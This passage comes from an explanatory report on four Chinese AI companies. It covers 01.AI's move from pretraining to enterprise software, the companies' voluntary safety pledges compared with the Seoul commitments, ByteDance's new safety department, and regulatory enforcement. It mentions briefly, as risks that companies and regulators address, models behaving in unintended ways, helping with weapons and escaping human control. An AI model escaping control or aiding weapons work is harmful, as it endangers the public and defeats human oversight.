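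Its strongest model was Yi-Lightning, which ranked sixth on LMArena in October 2024, ahead of the GPT-4o version OpenAI had released that May. Lee put the training cost at about US$3 million, for 2,000 Nvidia H100s running for a month. That figure is plausible, since it works out to about US$2 per chip per hour, a normal rental price, but it excludes salaries, data and failed experiments.

### From pretraining to "Boss AI"

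Two months later, in mid-December 2024, Lee began to dismantle the pretraining effort. 01.AI told its pretraining and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. Alibaba's Qwen division made offers to members of the pretraining team, and Alibaba Cloud took in the infrastructure team. Alibaba, a major investor in 01.AI, was to train the very large models in a joint laboratory, while 01.AI made smaller ones. Lee denied a rumour that he had sold the teams to Alibaba, but 01.AI had still given up the people it needed to compete with the largest models.

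In January 2025 Lee still intended to pretrain models up to the size of Yi-Lightning. By March he had dropped that plan too, and 01.AI was customising DeepSeek's models for companies in finance, gaming and law. Lee said in an interview cited in The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* that pretraining made sense only for a company with "hundreds of millions of users".

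01.AI closed its public developer platform in 2026. According to the Internet Info Agency (2026), it stopped new registrations and payments on 10 August and announced that access to its models would end at midnight on 3 September, with refunds available until 3 December. It described the closure as part of its move to business customers. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026) confirms that the service stopped in September.

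The company now fine-tunes open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and adds software that lets executives search data scattered across their organisation. Lee calls the main product "Boss AI" and the company "the Palantir of China", after the American data-analysis firm, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. 01.AI installs the software on customers' own machines, has about 240 employees and does roughly half its business abroad. It is helping to develop a Kazakh language model in Kazakhstan, according to 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026).

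01.AI's sales are growing from a low base. Revenue was a little over 100 million yuan (US$14 million) in 2024, and Lee told staff that audited revenue reached 250 million yuan in 2025, on orders of 500 million. Accounts of this year's orders conflict. 达摩财经 reported that Lee told staff orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan by May, while 每日经济新闻 gives 1.5 billion as the target for all of 2026. The audited revenue is a safer guide to the size of the business.

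Lee plans to list 01.AI in Hong Kong in 2027. In October 2026, state investors in Hangzhou agreed to invest several hundred million yuan in the company, which agreed to move its headquarters there from Beijing.

### Cost, chips, free models or focus

Lee's main explanation is that start-ups could not afford to train the largest models. Estimates of the computation used in a single training run only partly support this. The estimate for Yi-Lightning assumes that the chips used to train it ran at 40 per cent of peak speed. The estimates for the other models are based on the number of active parameters and training tokens.

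| Pretraining run | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Baichuan 2, 13 billion parameters (2023) | 2×10^23 |
| Yi-34B (2023) | 6×10^23 |
| Baichuan-M1, 14 billion parameters (2025) | 1.7×10^24 |
| Yi-Lightning (2024) | 2×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3×10^24 |
| Illustrative run on 200 trillion tokens, from the ByteDance section | 6×10^25 |

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took only about 1.6 times as much computation as Yi-Lightning, and DeepSeek estimated the chip rental for training it at US$5.6 million. Either start-up could have paid that. Baichuan had raised its US$690 million five months before V3 came out, and 01.AI had reportedly raised several hundred million dollars in August 2024.

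Baichuan and 01.AI could not have kept paying for training runs as the runs grew. At Yi-Lightning's price, the illustrative run would cost about US$90 million, and generating its synthetic data would cost another US$150 million. The total of US$240 million is about 17 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue and excludes salaries and failed experiments.

They also had little prospect of earning the money back. DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu joined it. By early 2025 prices had fallen below cost and start-ups could not match them, according to a comment in Jiemian News (界面新闻). An investor told the same outlet that some of the leading start-ups had enough cash for two or three years and others for little more than one.

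01.AI reassigned its teams before DeepSeek released V3 or R1, so DeepSeek's free models explain less of Lee's retreat than later accounts suggest. 潮新闻's *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (2026) and The Next Web both present the retreat as a response to DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek's success does explain why Lee gave up the smaller models within weeks of promising to continue them. For Baichuan, Alibaba's free models mattered more than DeepSeek's because they gave it a base for M2.

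Chip controls were probably a secondary cause. In November 2023 Lee told Bloomberg that 01.AI had stockpiled enough chips for about 18 months. In January 2025 he said that the company owned none and rented what it used, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim unless another firm held the chips. He did not say on either occasion that a shortage had stopped a training run. Zhipu and Moonshot faced the same US rules and kept competing on general models.

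Wang and Lee both say that they chose to focus. Wang's account is more convincing, because he had talked about medicine from the beginning and lost his co-founders over it. His interest explains why Baichuan went into medicine, but not why it stopped training general models when it did. Lee moved from consumer apps abroad to business customers in 2024, then to separate companies for games and finance, then to DeepSeek and "Boss AI". That looks more like a search for revenue, and Lee has been fairly open about it. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in an interview that KrASIA published in English, that a company without a profitable application is essentially running a laboratory.

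Baichuan and 01.AI most likely stopped competing on general models because they did not expect enough revenue from them. Both companies could have trained another good model, but neither had a way to earn enough from it to fund the next one.

Some other start-ups did find the money. By July 2026 Moonshot was planning a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of US$30 billion, and in August it had the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Arena. Zhipu has already listed in Hong Kong, and 01.AI now adapts its GLM, among other models, for customers. Lee was too pessimistic about these companies when he predicted in spring 2025, according to TechNode, that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would be the three main model developers left in China.

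## What the four companies have promised and disclosed on safety

Baidu, ByteDance and 01.AI have signed the Chinese AI industry's main safety pledge, but Baichuan has not. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) published the pledge, which contains six voluntary promises, in December 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first 17 signatories by registered company name, so 01.AI appears as Beijing Zero One Everything Technology. ByteDance signed only through its cloud subsidiary, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, and the text does not specify whether the promises cover Seed's work before a model reaches the cloud.

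Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had also joined by July 2025, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. There is no public report of Baichuan joining since.

### The six promises

| Subject | What a signatory promises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams | Put a named leader in charge of safety, form a team to assess risks, set "risk baselines" and take precautions when releasing open models | Whether the company has announced a team |
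| 2. Testing | Have experts red-team each model (deliberately try to make it fail or cause harm) before every release or update | How the released model behaves, but not what the company tested beforehand |
| 3. Data | Look for training data that someone has tampered with, encrypt users' data and stop models from leaking it | Very little, unless data leaks |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, stage practice attacks on them and prepare for emergencies | Very little |
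| 5. Transparency | Publish safety measures and each model's abilities, suitable uses, limits and risks | Nearly everything |
| 6. Research | Study the risks of new systems such as agents and robots, and share the findings | Published research |

The second promise is demanding for ByteDance. The company updates its Evolving model two to four times a month, so its experts should red-team that model 24 to 48 times a year. Signatories also promise to prioritize testing large models' general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as their performance in fields such as health care, finance and law.

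The promise to set risk baselines is much looser. Each company sets its own baselines, need not publish them, and does not commit to any particular action if a model exceeds them. The text includes no penalties for breaking any of the six promises and does not appoint anyone to check that the companies keep them.

### No promise to hold a model back

The British and South Korean governments had announced a similar pledge, the Seoul commitments, with 16 companies in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) concludes from the shared wording that the Chinese pledge was probably modelled on it. Under both pledges, companies promise to red-team their models, disclose what the models can and cannot do, and make someone inside the company responsible for safety. The Chinese pledge covers data and infrastructure in more detail and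 includes open models, which many Chinese developers release.

The Seoul signatories also promise to set thresholds for severe risks. They commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds (text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*). The Chinese pledge has no equivalent.

A company's testers might find that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that none of the company's safeguards reliably prevents this. If that risk is above the company's threshold, the Seoul commitments rule out a release. A company that has signed only the Chinese pledge should find the danger and warn the public about it, but it could release the model without breaking an explicit promise.

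Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI, and that red lines could have looked too restrictive after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but Singer infers it from the government's general policy, not from any account of how the pledge was drafted.

01.AI is the only one of the four companies that has signed both pledges. MLex (2025) reported that 01.AI and another Chinese start-up, MiniMax, were among the organisations the UK government added to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed signatories to publishing a safety framework, explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks, by the AI summit in France. That summit took place the week after 01.AI was added to the list, which left the company almost no time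 to publish one.

01.AI does not seem to have published a framework later either. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by an organisation that tests AI models, includes it among the signatories without one. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), none of the Chinese signatories had met the commitments.

01.AI's signature was also oddly timed, because the company was giving up pretraining. It now adapts models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and could in principle rely on their frameworks, but none of the three had published one as of mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Baidu and ByteDance, which still train very large models, have not signed the Seoul commitments.

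### Why a voluntary pledge could lead to rules

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the AIIA, and a think tank under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs its secretariat. Companies that sign an AIIA pledge are therefore also showing the ministry what they are willing to do.

As a precedent, Singer cites AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials, which made recommendations and wrote an industry self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020. This work became a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A pledge lets officials find out which measures companies can accept before making any of them compulsory.

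If the government does the same with the December 2024 commitments, the promises on testing and transparency are the most likely to become rules, because companies have already accepted them. The commitments don't include a duty to withhold a dangerous model, so that rule would need another source. This forecast is tentative because it rests on one precedent, and regulators already require a security assessment before the public launch of many AI services.

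### The 2025 framework

CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed network of research institutions, presented a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The first five promises stayed essentially the same.

The revised sixth promise, which is about preventing "risks in frontier fields", moves the emphasis from systems that behave in unintended ways to people who misuse them. In the 2024 version, signatories promised to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. In the new one, they promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. Concordia AI points out that CAICT removed the references to agents and robots and did not define the new risks.

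At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. None of these appears in the text that companies are supposed to follow.

In a seventh promise, companies agree to take part in international discussions of AI safety and to share what they have learned about finding, assessing and reducing risks. They also agree to support public education and training in AI.

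Sources disagree about whether companies had to sign again. AI Frontiers describes the framework as a second round of commitments and says DeepSeek and others were "conspicuously absent". A reader objected that the framework was only the AIIA's plan for further work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign. CAICT's announcement supports the objection more than the article, because it includes no new list of signatories and describes future work with the companies that had signed. Concordia AI likewise counted the five newcomers as additions to the original 17. There is little reason to think that any of the original signatories refused the new text, but there is also little evidence that Baidu, Volcano Engine or 01.AI formally accepted the seventh promise.

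CAICT has also published 43 short descriptions of how companies carry out the first six promises. It began collecting the descriptions in March 2025. They cover common practices rather than reporting on each company, and Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company does. For example, a reader cannot learn from them how Baidu red-teamed a particular model or whether 01.AI still has a safety team. CAICT said in July 2025 that it would do further disclosure and testing, but it does not appear to have released results for individual companies since.

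### What the companies disclose themselves

Baidu's technical report on Ernie 5.0 mostly covers the model's design, training and scores on tests of ability. It partly meets the fifth promise, because Baidu admits some of the model's weaknesses, as ByteDance did with Seed 2.0. But these weaknesses limit usefulness, and customers would discover them anyway. Tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or will ignore its instructions reveal much more about danger, and outsiders would need those results to judge a safety promise.

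ByteDance has recently announced more safety work than the other three. In August 2026 it reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed and Douyin (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). In October Seed announced its own safety department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment here means getting a model to act as people intend and stay within safety limits, and preparedness means getting ready for severe risks before models can cause them.

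Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites an internal email, first reported by the Chinese newspaper The Paper, under which Seed's department is to write specifications for how models should behave, train models to follow them, assess risks and monitor for new ones. The department will work on agents, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on unintended behaviour by the models themselves. Including unintended behaviour makes its task wider than the revised sixth promise would require.

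The Paper called Seed the first leading Chinese AI lab with a separate safety and alignment department. ByteDance may have acted on its promise to set up a safety team before creating the department, since 第一财经 reported that Seed's existing Responsible AI team would move into it, along with part of the team that works on chat. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui. The main change may therefore be that safety researchers now have more standing inside Seed and a wider range of risks to work on.

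Seed is also hiring ten safety researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. In its recruitment post, it promises them computing power and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build its main models, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Keeping that promise would take a lot of computing power, which Seed is already short of, because safety researchers need to retrain models and run long tests of agents. Nobody outside ByteDance can see how it divides up its chips, so the promise is hard to check.

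Seed says it will also seek independent testing and work with universities. This could be the most useful part of the plan for outsiders if the testers can examine a model before release and publish their findings. Press accounts of the email and the post do not mention either condition, or any threshold at which ByteDance would hold a model back.

Baichuan has signed neither pledge, but it publishes hallucination rates, which relate to the risk that matters most to its customers, wrong medical advice. Health care is one of the fields that signatories of the Chinese pledge promise to test. Accuracy is only part of safety, because a model that answers medical questions correctly could also give correct answers to someone who wants to cause harm.

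01.AI has the opposite record, with two signatures and very little published about its own practice. Its software now searches customers' internal data, so the promises on access control and data leaks are probably more relevant to its work than thresholds for frontier models. Its customers can check more easily than the public whether it keeps those promises.

### Outside assessments and public statements

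The best-known index of AI companies' safety practices does not cover any of the four companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Of the three Chinese companies graded, Zhipu (listed as Z.ai) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D minus, and DeepSeek received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C plus.

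The reviewers criticised all three Chinese companies for having no published safety framework and for leaving extreme risks to government guidance. They gave Zhipu credit for being more open than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey. Baidu and ByteDance would probably also lose marks for having no published framework. ByteDance set up its new department after the institute had finished collecting evidence, so the department could earn it some credit in a future edition.

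The companies' leaders have said little in public to fill these gaps. Robin Li proposed four ethical principles for AI in May 2018 and put safety and control first. Kai-Fu Lee warned in September 2021 that autonomous weapons were becoming deadlier and easier to obtain. Both statements predate the companies' current models, and neither amounts to a policy for them. No comparable statement by Wang Xiaochuan, or by Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo at ByteDance, has drawn wide attention. ByteDance came closest in Seed's recruitment post of 14 October 2026, which describes safety and alignment as core capabilities that will decide whether models can be used at scale. That gives Seed a commercial reason to invest in safety, particularly for agents, because customers will not trust unpredictable agents with important work.

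### What the regulator enforces

Chinese regulators do punish companies for some failures. On 28 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced action over three ByteDance products that had not properly labelled AI-generated content. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as the video editor CapCut (Jianying in China); Maoxiang (Catbox), where users create and talk to virtual characters; and Dreamina (Jimeng), which generates images and video. The regulator found that the products had broken the Cybersecurity Law as well as the rules on generative AI and labelling.

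China's 2025 labelling rules require a visible label for viewers and hidden data in the file that helps investigators trace its origin, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Local authorities summoned the operators, issued warnings and ordered them to fix the problem. They also penalised the employees responsible, but Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details. It is therefore unclear how severe the punishment was, or whether the products had left out labels entirely or only applied them badly.

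In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reported that a wider campaign against harmful AI content had led to more than 5.61 million deletions and action against more than 49,000 accounts. It named Doubao and Ernie Bot among the services that had tightened their checks on training data, restricted illegal output and improved their labelling, but did not publish test results for either chatbot. The cases it described involved fake disaster footage, impersonation, sexual content and material harmful to children, and none concerned a model's ability to help with weapons or to escape human control.
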